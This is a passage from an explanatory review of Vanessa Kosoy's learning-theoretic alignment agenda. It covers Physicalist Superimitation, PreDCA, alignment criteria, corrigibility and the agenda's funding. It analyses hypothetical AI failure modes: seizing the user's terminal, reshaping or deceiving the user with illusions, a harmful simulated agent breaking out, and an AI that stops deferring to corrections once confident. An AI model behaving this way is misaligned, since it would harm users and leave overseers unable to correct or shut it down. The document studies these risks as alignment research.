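Kosoy proposes to apply these theories through Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). A PSI agent would find its user inside its own model of the world, work out what the user wants, and pursue it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes PSI as an informal approach to a rigorous protocol. It also says the case for a theory of agents doesn't depend on PSI, since researchers could use the same theory to analyse other protocols, such as debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges. Kosoy's funding proposal for CORAL lists PSI as one candidate.

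For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI would do the following:

1. Find all the agents in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. Identify which of them is the user. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the values of the user in each hypothesis to judge the outcome under it.

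These steps define what the AI should maximise, not how to compute it. No real AI could examine every hypothesis this way, but Kosoy hopes that a feasible algorithm will approximate the result, as efficient learners already do in small worlds without traps.

She sees two advantages in PSI over other protocols. First, the AI should lose little capability, because it aims directly at goals in the world, with no limits on its knowledge or methods and no need for people to understand its plans. It may still lose some performance, for example from adjusting the prior to deal with traps. Second, she thinks PSI is the only protocol with an explanation of how to keep harmful agents out of the AI's hypotheses.

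### From PreDCA to PSI

The first version, from 2022, was called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Under each hypothesis, the AI would find its precursors and use a rough classifier to sort them into benign, malign and irrelevant. A malign precursor suggests that a hostile superintelligence is simulating the AI's surroundings, so the AI would discard any hypothesis that contained one. It would then pursue a combination of the human precursors' goals.

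The definition of a precursor had a gap. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a certain programmer created the AI. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI must ask what would have happened if she had not created it, but the hypothesis excludes that possibility, so the theory gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's choice open. The classifier was another weakness, because it needed input from outside computer science and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building it. The human precursors might also include everyone in the past whose actions could have prevented the AI, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

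| | PreDCA as first proposed | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals count | All human precursors | One user |
| How the AI finds them | They could have prevented its existence | They are in a short causal loop with it |
| Protection against hostile simulators | A classifier for malign agents | A conjecture that the AI and its user will agree |
| Combining hypotheses | Normalised utilities or a vote | Expected utility, with optional bargaining |

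Most of these changes began as additions to PreDCA in 2022, before Kosoy renamed it. More recent discussions call the approach "computational superimitation", or COSI.

### Doing better than the person

A courier has ten addresses to visit, which can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The courier always drives to the nearest remaining address, and occasionally takes a wrong turn. A simple imitator would copy everything, including the wrong turns. A better one would leave out the wrong turns but still go to the nearest address every time. A superimitator would infer that the courier wants a short route, and then find the shortest by checking every order.

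Most research on learning goals from behaviour aims only to match the person, or to do better by removing noise. Superimitation is harder because the AI must both infer a person's goals and achieve them better than the person does, and these requirements conflict. An AI can presumably infer someone's goals perfectly only if that person is an ideal agent, but then there is nothing to improve. If the person is imperfect, the inferred goals will be slightly wrong. For example, a courier whose routes are 10% too long gains nothing from an AI whose mistakes about the goal make the results more than 10% worse.

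The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person, and Kosoy considers three.

- Better inputs and outputs. The AI could have more sensors and more ways to act. But if the person's utility depends on their own experiences, the AI might arrange to have those experiences itself, which would do nothing for the person.
- Working in parallel. The AI could act alongside the person and optimise what the person observes. It might then feed them pleasant illusions. It would also have to see everything they see, which is hard to arrange.
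- More computing power. The AI could run programs faster than the person can think, or run programs that the person can't run at all.

She prefers the third, which is how the courier's AI finds its route. This approach requires a theory of metacognitive agents, which run programs before they act. The first two might also become acceptable if the AI could value things beyond its own observations.

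Mind uploading is a useful comparison for PSI. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* describes an uploaded person who can pause time to think as a trivial solution to alignment in principle, though brain-scanning technology is decades behind AI. An upload has the person's habits as well as their goals, so an uploaded courier might keep driving to the nearest address until it thought of something better. PSI would separate the goals from the habits without a brain scan. This makes it more ambitious than uploading, but the AI might mistake habits for goals or goals for habits, a risk that uploading avoids.

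### Finding the right agent

To infer someone's goals, the AI needs to know their policy, which includes what they would do in situations that never arise, so watching them can't reveal all of it. It is also unclear what counts as the person's inputs and outputs. These could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the edge of the brain, and they might include inner speech. Even if the designers settled this, they would still have to convey it to the AI. An AI that receives signals from sensors on someone's muscles, for example, might mistake the sensors for the person.

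Kosoy proposes treating the person as a program. The bridge transform determines which programs a hypothetical universe runs, and ADAM, her measure of agency, would determine which of those are agents. A program specifies a response to every input, so finding the right program gives the AI the person's whole policy. Kosoy suspects that a metacognitive version of ADAM would treat some of a person's inner life as running programs and reading the results. The AI would then infer values from thoughts as well as visible behaviour.

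The universe contains many agents, including animals, other AIs and people long dead. To single out the user, the designers could start the AI in a room with one person, who reads everything on its screen while a camera shows the AI much of what the person does. The AI and the person would affect each other within seconds, and no other agent would interact with the AI as closely during its early history.

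In 2022, Kosoy suggested identifying the user as the agent who gets the most information from the AI soonest and whose actions affect the AI soonest. For example, if the AI prints a symbol chosen at random from a set of 64, someone reading the screen receives all 6 bits of information about the choice. A neighbour who later hears only whether the session went well receives at most 1 bit. This approach requires a definition of causation between programs, and one idea is to apply the bridge transform twice to find which programs affect whether others run.

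The room must contain no other agent that scores above the ADAM threshold. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect. The rule about discarding hypotheses adds another danger, because if a colleague were reading the same screen, the AI might count two users in the true description of the world and discard that description, however well it fitted the evidence.

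PSI infers values only from the user's past, up to the moment the AI begins to influence them. Otherwise, the AI would have an incentive to turn the user into someone easier to satisfy. But this means that if the user changes their mind after talking to the AI, their earlier values determine how much, if at all, the change counts.

### Acting for a user whose values are uncertain

The AI may never be sure which hypothesis is true, so it has to weigh users with different values. Suppose it gives 70% probability to a hypothesis in which the user wants tea and 30% to one in which the user wants coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and the delay from asking subtracts 1.

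| Policy | User wants tea (70%) | User wants coffee (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Serve coffee | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The AI asks, even though nobody programmed it to. If it couldn't ask, it would serve tea. But tripling every utility under the coffee hypothesis would raise the value of serving coffee to 9, and the AI would serve coffee instead. The person's behaviour can't show which scale is right, because it would be the same on either. For PreDCA, Kosoy said only that the AI would normalise the utility functions somehow, or let the hypotheses vote.

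In an optional further stage of PSI, the AI also infers each possible user's prior and then finds a bargain between all the possible users. This is meant to allow "acausal trade", in which agents who can't communicate still benefit from taking each other's wishes into account.

Suppose the user is Ann under one hypothesis and Ben under the other. Ann would like some forests to survive if Ben's world is the real one, and Ben would like some museums to survive if Ann's is. Both wishes would take little to grant. The basic policy doesn't take them into account and is worth 10 to each person by their own prior and values. One deal would raise this to 13 for both, and another to 15 for Ann and 11 for Ben. Nash bargaining, a standard method from game theory, selects the deal with the largest product of gains. The first deal gives 3 × 3 = 9 and the second 5 × 1 = 5, so the AI chooses the first.

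Doubling Ann's utilities would double both products and leave the choice unchanged. But the bargaining starts from the policy chosen by expected utility, and that policy depends on the scales, so bargaining doesn't entirely remove the problem.

### What would count as aligned?

A proof that PSI works would need a definition of success. Kosoy proposes Criterion A, under which an AI is aligned if it approximately maximises

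$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_H}[U_H]$$

where U<sub>H</sub> is the user's utility function and ζ<sub>H</sub> represents the user's beliefs. A rational user who had to choose an AI would choose by this standard, because these are the only values and beliefs the user has to choose with.

An AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still end up knowing more than the user, because it can gather more evidence. Suppose a user finds some mushrooms and thinks there is a 20% chance that they are poisonous. A safe meal is worth 1, poisoning is worth −10 and going without is worth 0. Eating them untested has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. An AI that starts from the same beliefs but can test the mushrooms reliably is worth 0.8, since it serves them only if they are safe. An AI that was certain from the start that wild mushrooms are harmless would serve them untested, so the user should reject it.

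The criterion requires both axiological alignment, meaning that the AI has the user's values, and epistemic alignment, meaning that its beliefs start out close enough to the user's. Axiological alignment roughly corresponds to what other researchers call outer alignment. Kosoy argues that epistemic alignment implies inner alignment, the absence of harmful agents that arise inside a learning system. In learning theory, such an agent would be part of a hypothesis. An AI with the wrong initial beliefs might adopt a hypothesis that the user would never have accepted, such as one in which a distant superintelligence is simulating the AI's surroundings. Or it might be certain that running programs has no side effects, and run a harmful simulated agent that then breaks out.

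Axiological alignment depends on whether people are physicalist agents, who see themselves as part of the universe, or Cartesian agents, who put their own viewpoint at the centre. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers three designs.

| User | AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physicalist | Under the original theory, people would have to accept the monotonicity principle |
| Cartesian | "Transcartesian", with the user's viewpoint at the centre | Kosoy has only a very early sketch |
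| Cartesian | Physicalist | The AI must translate the user's values, and under the original theory it would ignore some harms |

The conservative bridge transform removes the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy had considered the biggest issue for PSI. This eases the first and third difficulties but doesn't settle which kind of agent people are.

### Why the AI might share its user's beliefs

Epistemic alignment rests on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Robert Aumann proved a related theorem about ordinary Bayesians. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

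Cartesian agents can disagree badly because each one's prior concerns its own observations. Suppose Alice is far more influential than Bob, so a distant simulator has a reason to fool her but not him. Before accounting for where their own viewpoints are in the universe, both put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against living in the simulation. If Alice's viewpoint takes 20 fewer bits to specify in the simulation than in the ordinary universe, her odds shift by a factor of about a million, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour. Bob's viewpoint gets no such advantage, so he still thinks he is very unlikely to be in the simulation.

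Physicalist agents don't need these extra bits, and they have a further reason to agree. Alice observes Bob closely, so a simulation that fools her has to include him. A physicalist Bob believes he exists wherever the universe runs his program, so he must take the possibility of being in the simulation as seriously as she does. If Alice is the AI and Bob is its user, a simulator can't convince the AI of a hypothesis that the user has no reason to believe. Both could still be wrong, but Criterion A requires only that the AI act well according to the user's beliefs.

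The conjecture isn't precise enough to prove. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs" would have to be defined in terms of behaviour. Nobody has specified how similar the priors must be or how much evidence the agents must share. In 2022, Kosoy also wondered whether the agents need similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, because the AI infers its utility function from the user and would have to agree with the user about the world to do so correctly.

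Simulators might also use a crude copy of the user that fools the AI but is too simple for the user to count as themselves. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be indistinguishable from the real user to an AI watching closely. If a crude copy still fooled the AI, the designers could make the agent detector accept such copies, so that the AI and its user would again be in the same position. But the AI might then infer its values from a crude copy.

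Another concern is the difference between the AI's prior and the user's, which Kosoy expects to resemble the difference between two programming languages. This hardly matters if the agent can learn from its mistakes. But in a world with traps, a user might give a 1% chance to a disaster that the AI considers a thousand times less likely, and the AI might not get a chance to correct its mistake. Kosoy thinks PSI may have to rely more heavily on the prior it infers from the user.

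One reader of the PreDCA proposal asked whether harmful agents could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, rather than inside a hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that mathematicians had shown, or at least conjectured, to find the correct hypothesis with high probability. This satisfied the reader, but no such algorithm exists yet for agents of this kind. The reply also doesn't apply to a neural network trained without such a guarantee.

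### What each step depends on

| Step | What it needs | Support so far | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the running programs | The bridge transform and a simplicity prior over universes | Theorems in forum posts for the transform, an informal idea for the prior | The AI misses its user or finds one that isn't there |
| Recognise agents | A physicalist ADAM that covers realistic agents | Informal idea | The user doesn't count as an agent, or a pet does |
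| Identify the user | A definition of causation between programs | Informal idea | The AI serves someone else |
| Infer the user's values | A proof that an imperfect agent's behaviour nearly determines its goals | Informal idea; the conjecture for ideal agents was false as first stated | The AI skilfully pursues something the user doesn't want |
| Adopt those values | A physicalist theory that can express them and in which agents can learn | Theorems in a forum post on removing the monotonicity principle, none on learning | The AI ignores some harms or never learns to prevent them |
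| Share the user's beliefs | The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | Informal idea | A hostile simulation hypothesis directs the AI's plans |
| Outperform the user | A theory of metacognitive agents | Informal idea | The AI is no better than its user |
| Choose a policy | A frugal prior and a guarantee that covers traps | Partial theorems in papers, under restrictive assumptions | The AI is too slow, or makes an irreversible mistake |

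If the AI fails to outperform its user, it is useless but does no harm. Mistakes about who the user is or what they value are much more dangerous, because the AI's skill then works against the user. The steps that identify the user and their values have only informal support, and even a perfect theory of learning wouldn't make up for a failure in one of them.

### Do people have values that an AI could find?

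A common objection is that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes people have reasonably well-defined values, since otherwise the question would make no sense. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use successfully even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

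This is a good reply to someone who says that people have no values at all, but it doesn't show that one utility function describes a person well enough for a powerful AI to maximise it. Astronomers know roughly how much error their approximation introduces, but nobody knows this for human values.

People may also contain several agents, or want different things at different times. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. After 30 days, they will regret choosing to wait. Kosoy suggests that the different selves might cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. If they don't, the theory may need an extension. She prefers to start with the simplest model and change it once researchers understand it and see that it is inadequate. She would also compare the finished theory with cognitive science, and doesn't expect philosophical argument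 alone to settle the matter.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* doubts that anyone can specify the relationship between an AI and a particular person precisely enough. For example, if the designers define the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. PSI addresses this example by identifying the user from the AI's early history and ignoring what the AI arranges later. But every definition in PSI could still contain a mistake that a powerful AI would exploit. The article also objects that very few people understand superimitation's assumptions well enough to question them, and expresses hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem. Kosoy replied that CORAL wants critics, and that the theory would need much more development and testing before anyone built a superintelligence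 on it.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reviewed Kosoy's general approach in 2021, before PreDCA and PSI existed. He questioned her assumption that powerful AI will reason in a roughly Bayesian way, since many reinforcement learning algorithms don't appear to. Kosoy answered that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must, in the long run, do nearly as well as a Bayesian agent with some natural prior. She believes this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody can yet describe the prior or say how fast the learning is. Even if she is right, this would help more with predicting what such systems can learn than with making them follow PSI, because a network can predict the world well without containing separate hypotheses that someone could search for a user.

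### Values or obedience?

PSI doesn't aim to make AI corrigible, though many alignment researchers want this. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Kosoy doesn't find corrigibility a very natural concept, and therefore expects it to be hard to define and build.

She does think weak versions may be possible. One is her "Hippocratic principle", which says that an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone. In 2021, she described an algorithm meant to satisfy it. The AI and the user take turns at the same keyboard, and the user keeps estimating how likely they are to finish or fail at their task within the next hour, day or month without further help. The AI learns which actions improve these estimates, and hands control back when it isn't sure what to do.

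This algorithm continued a series of designs that each required less of the user than the last. An early version of delegation needed a user whose most likely action was always the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning needed a user who sometimes took the best action and never entered a trap. The 2021 algorithm required even less, but still needed a user who could judge their own prospects reasonably well. Kosoy has suggested combining the Hippocratic principle with PreDCA to prevent disasters caused by the AI's ignorance.

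She listed the lack of corrigibility among PreDCA's weaknesses. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people and their values, it defers to them only as far as those values require. In the drinks example, asking is worth 9 and serving tea is worth 10 times the probability that the user wants tea, so the AI stops asking once that probability exceeds 90%.

The user's complaints may be evidence against a wrong hypothesis even when the AI is confident in it, but they don't help correct a faulty rule for inferring values. For example, if the rule treats a smoker's craving as something the smoker values, the AI could correctly predict that the smoker will object to being given cigarettes and still keep supplying them. Kosoy hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would let people catch such mistakes, but PSI doesn't yet include any.

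## How far from a usable protocol does the agenda say it is?

Kosoy's plan for turning PSI into a working system has no dates, but she has commented several times on how much work is left. In 2018, she called the agenda's results coarse and its models over-simplified. About a year after she and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, on which PSI depends, she reported little progress on its open problems because she had mostly worked on regret bounds for bandits. She had found no new flaws in the theory, and it was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. She considered PreDCA, which she had invented in the meantime, the most promising route to alignment she knew of.

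Most of the agenda's work was still ahead in April 2023, when Kosoy published *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project.

Kosoy looked back on that article for LessWrong's 2023 Review, the forum's annual reassessment of older posts, held from December 2024 to February 2025. She listed several new results, including her proposal for removing the monotonicity principle. She singled out haggling as the most promising approach to situations with many agents, but described the search for a language in which to write a frugal prior as "still very much open". She thought the main thing holding the agenda back was that it had too few competent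 researchers for the problems that were ready to work on.

The most recent of these statements is Kosoy's proposal on the funding site Manifund to hire a third researcher for CORAL. She writes that the theory will "ultimately" help people prove that alignment protocols work. Like her earlier statements, the proposal doesn't estimate how many years this will take.

Kosoy's 2023 claim that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project is hard to test, because the agenda has so many separate directions. One MATS project tried to repair infra-Bayesian logic, in which some operations weren't continuous, so a tiny change in the input could make the result jump. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* reports that the project tried several mathematical settings for the logic and found none that worked. The conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour nearly determines its goal was false as first stated. Kosoy's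 own lower bounds show that agents learn some natural kinds of law extremely slowly. These setbacks are compatible with her optimism, because each ruled out one version of an idea and left others to try. But this also means that hardly any single failure would count against the agenda as a whole.

### From an informal idea to a machine

The plan that Kosoy set out in 2023 has four steps:

1. Develop the foundations until there are fairly good solutions to the five problems, and to any others that emerge along the way.
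2. Make PSI rigorous, and then gradually more realistic.
3. Answer the questions from outside computer science on which the design or its guarantee depends.
4. Build the system.

The steps can overlap, but PSI has second priority until the foundations are much more advanced. Kosoy expects it to pass through these stages:

| Stage | What people would have |
|---|---|
| Informal model | A design inspired by mathematics but not fully rigorous |
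| Toy model | A rigorous design that relies on completely unrealistic assumptions |
| Semi-realistic model | A design that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, such as a halt to all capabilities research and 100 years to get the AI working |
| Implementation | A real system, with evidence that the assumptions behind its guarantee hold |

In 2023, PSI was an informal model. The toy model would go through several versions. The earliest might need unlimited computing time or not even be computable. A later one might run in time polynomial in the number of possible hypotheses. The last might run in time polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description, which is far more demanding.

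Even the semi-realistic model would not be a usable protocol. It would help researchers learn which features of the design matter for alignment and which they could safely change. Engineers might then implement an algorithm with a proved guarantee and formally verify that the code satisfies it, or they might build something only loosely based on the model and argue that the differences don't matter. The second option would bring back some of the informal reasoning that Kosoy wants to avoid, although researchers would at least know from the theory what the argument had to establish. Whether the system would resemble a neural network depends mainly on what researchers discover about computational limits.

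Nothing in Kosoy's later self-review or in CORAL's proposal suggests that PSI has become a toy model. The proposal's three main areas of research are all foundational. This follows the plan, but it also means PSI has advanced mostly through work on the theories it depends on. For example, Ogren's proofs about the monotonicity principle removed an objection to PSI but did not make the protocol itself rigorous.

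Kosoy had suggested a fairly modest starting point for a toy model, which was to study superimitation in a setting with a clear boundary between agent and world, using ADAM to infer the goals. But the false conjecture arose in this setup, so someone would have to repair it first.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* ends with "See you all in 2028" and a footnote that reads "I hope...". Kosoy probably had a third overview in mind, since the first two appeared in 2018 and 2023. She set no technical target for 2028, and neither her self-review nor CORAL's proposal mentions the date again. Unless work on PSI itself speeds up, the protocol may still be informal when the next overview appears.

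### Papers promised and delivered

Kosoy's self-review for LessWrong mentioned several pieces of unfinished work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's survey of work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025, provides one way to check whether they appeared. It lists only a selection of the agenda's output, so a missing item may still exist.

| Work in progress at the time of the self-review | What happened |
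|---|---|
| Appel's theory of infra-Bayesian regret bounds | A paper appeared in April 2025 |
| Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning | A paper appeared in June 2025 |
| A draft by MATS scholars on compositional polytope MDPs, which Kosoy hoped they would finish in 2025 | Not on the survey's list |
| Szűcs's research on hidden rewards | Not on the survey's list |
| An in-depth analysis of metacognitive agents | Kosoy has formal definitions, but her account of how such agents deal with traps has no regret bound |

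Both papers that Kosoy said were coming appeared within about six months. Ogren's full account of the new bridge transform came out in April 2025. The three papers on predicting sequences, a direction Kosoy had recently described as wide open, followed in 2026. This is a good record for such a small group. Most of the late or missing work either was the responsibility of people other than Kosoy and Appel or concerns metacognitive agents, on which the agenda's treatment of traps increasingly depends.

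Easier explanations of the theory have also been slow to arrive. Readers who struggled with the 2021 article on physicalism heard that Appel was working on a textbook on infra-Bayesianism. One of them worried that the textbook would also be too hard, and asked for an explanation with almost no mathematics. Gelb's more accessible introduction appeared in 2025, nearly five years after the original posts.

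### Trying to grow

In 2023, Kosoy planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers, and hoped this would speed up progress significantly. Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a project doesn't help much. Kosoy thought this didn't apply to her own agenda, because it had many problems that people could work on in parallel.

ALTER had already offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution submitted before October 2023. Entrants had just over a year and could choose from eight topics, including traps, population games and infra-Bayesian logic. A winning entry needed either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected definition with a range of natural properties. A panel of judges also had to give it at least 12 out of 16 points. Kosoy organised the prize mainly to find people ALTER could hire, and she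 saw it as a way to identify those who could work with little guidance. ALTER received one submission, which the judges didn't consider good enough.

The failed contest suggests that the open problems are ready mainly for people who already know the theory. The evidence is limited, since this was only one contest, the standard was high, and strong candidates may not have wanted to spend months on work that might earn nothing. Newcomers have made more progress with Kosoy's help, as Gabor did on haggling and Cataltepe on string machines. If most newcomers need this much support, her time also limits the agenda's growth, and Soares is at least partly right.

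Money has been another limit. In February 2025, Kosoy invited people to join a programme for future researchers on the agenda (*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship*). She later said it would not run that year because she lacked funding. Szűcs and Alex Flint have run an online course in statistical learning theory. In January 2026, Kosoy offered to mentor people through a summer fellowship run by another organisation, PIBBSS. She said CORAL might offer exceptional fellows a paid position afterwards, if it could afford to.

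Kosoy was an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund when Petillo interviewed her in December 2023. CORAL's proposal reports spending of about $400,000 in the previous year. Part of this came from the same two organisations, which paid Kosoy directly. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Arb Research's survey also lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving as funders.

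The proposed budget covered about a year's salary and expenses for the third researcher. Kosoy listed three ways the project might fail: CORAL might not find anyone suitable, the new researcher might not be skilled enough, or the chosen line of research might not work. By March 2026, the proposal had raised nothing and Manifund listed it as not funded. Nobody had left a comment explaining why, so the lack of funding is weak evidence of what donors thought of the research. The support from elsewhere suggests that several institutions consider the agenda worth modest funding, but they haven't funded the expansion Kosoy wanted.

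Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of three people work full-time on the agenda. It estimates five to ten for a related effort to prove that safety methods work in the limit, and more than 500 for the training techniques AI companies use to improve their models' behaviour.

If three researchers have worked on the agenda full-time since April 2023, they have done about 11 person-years of work. Thirty equally skilled people could do that much in under five months if they could divide the work efficiently. This gives some support to Kosoy's view that slow progress so far doesn't show that the problems are intractable. But the agenda has remained very small despite more than three years of trying to recruit, which is a reason not to expect progress to speed up suddenly.

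### What outsiders make of it

Three short reviews of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* for LessWrong's 2023 Review were broadly favourable.

- The most enthusiastic came from a reader who had recommended the article to mathematicians. This reviewer considered the agenda underrated and expected its status to rise.
- Another reviewer called it very promising and liked its combination of theory and experiment, but wanted to see it connected to other work on supervising and controlling AI.
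- A more sceptical reviewer found the agenda aesthetically appealing and expected it to suit future AI systems surprisingly well. But they thought other approaches, which rely on automating alignment research, would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Ogren, who disclosed that Kosoy is his wife, wrote a fourth review. He thinks that the main plan is how a competent civilisation would solve alignment, and that some version of PSI could be provably aligned, given enough time and a few assumptions about people. But he writes that the agenda isn't close to being finished. He considers it far more likely to help in lesser ways, such as by revealing unknown dangers or providing individual tools that other researchers can use without the complete theory. For instance, an agent detector based on the bridge transform might be valuable in a system that had no guarantee of alignment.

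None of these reviews checks a proof or estimates how long the remaining work will take. Arb Research's survey doesn't do either, and its compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the field and spent only about two hours on each entry. The entry on the agenda describes its aims, lists some of its publications and refers readers to Matolcsi's critique. Kosoy was one of many people who commented on the survey as a whole. Outsiders have therefore encouraged the agenda, but they have done little of the detailed technical assessment that would show how much progress it has made.

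### Is there enough time?

Kosoy argues that people should make more time to solve alignment. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (31 December 2023), she distinguishes a strategy for solving the technical problem, such as having an AI learn human values, from a "metastrategy" for arriving at a solution in time. Under her "conservative" metastrategy, people would first stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible, except work that is part of solving alignment, and then develop the theory before building powerful systems.

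One commenter doubted that a competent civilisation would obviously choose this approach. They thought alignment researchers were too attached to mathematics and that machine learning, psychology and practical AI design would be more useful. These fields use mathematics but rarely depend on proving theorems. Another commenter agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, but was unsure that anyone could complete one, especially soon. If that doubt is justified, even a long pause might not be enough for Kosoy's plan.

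When Kosoy advertised the PIBBSS fellowship in January 2026, she called the agenda the last best chance of solving the technical problem, and the way to use any time that regulation might provide. She also supports campaigns for a pause in AI development. Her position is therefore more coherent than simply expecting theorists to outpace AI companies, which have continued to develop more capable systems. But the plan depends on a political success that the agenda's researchers can do little to bring about.

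One possible shortcut would be to align a more limited AI first. For example, people might build an AI that is superhuman at a few technical tasks but can't act outside them, and use it to prevent others from building dangerous systems. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of her brief posts, Kosoy argues that it would be easier to align a full superintelligence, through PSI or something similar. She adds that she would absolutely have to know such an AI was aligned before using it, and that her evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory with tested assumptions. On this view, people could not use a half-finished version of PSI in an emergency.

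She doesn't claim to know how quickly AI will develop. She thinks one AI might rapidly overtake all others, but considers the evidence far from conclusive. In another post, she described a possible "imitation plateau", in which AI reaches roughly human ability, and automates a great deal of work, before anyone discovers how to produce general intelligence directly. Progress towards much greater intelligence would then stall for a while. This could happen because learning to imitate a person may be easier than learning to act well in the open world. A powerful enough learner could have a hypothesis that describes a person's mind but none that describes the whole world around that person.

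A reader replied that people could combine many such imitators into something far more capable, then train a new AI to imitate the combination. Kosoy answered that the combination might be too complex for another system to learn. But she allowed that imitators might be superhuman in some respects, for example by running faster or making fewer mistakes.

A plateau of this kind would give theorists more time and a supply of artificial assistants. But the refutation of ETH in October 2026 makes a plateau harder to count on, because it shows that AI can produce important new ideas in the field the agenda draws on. Speed alone might explain the result, so it doesn't rule out a plateau. Kosoy also thought that AI researchers might help discover the missing ingredients of general intelligence and so end any plateau.

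### Could AI do the missing research?

The LessWrong reviewers disagreed about what automated research would mean for the agenda. The sceptic saw it as a reason to prefer other approaches. The most enthusiastic reviewer asked who was working out what "armies" of automated researchers should do, and suggested that one of their main tasks could be solving the problems Kosoy has identified. If a shortage of skilled people is the main limit on progress, AI could help more than any prize or fellowship has.

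This has begun on a small scale, with AI models filling in proof details for Kosoy's third paper on predicting sequences. CORAL's proposal doesn't mention using AI on the agenda's other open problems, and nobody appears to have announced that an AI working on its own has solved one of them.

Some of these problems are precise enough for such a system to attempt, including whether planning in a world with traps is PSPACE-hard, whether one of the factors in Kosoy's bandit bound is necessary, and whether a short program that tosses coins can be expected to produce a highly agentic policy. The system could also help by finding counterexamples. Readers found faults in the conjecture about inferring an ideal agent's goals soon after Kosoy published it, and an AI might have found them before publication.

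However, most of the problems PSI needs solved have not yet been stated precisely. The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, for example, still lacks a definition of "similar beliefs". ALTER's prize rules reflected this by allowing either a good definition or a hard theorem to win. An AI could propose definitions and work out their consequences much faster than three people can. But a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Researchers would still have to judge whether a formal definition of "the user" picks out the person in front of the screen.
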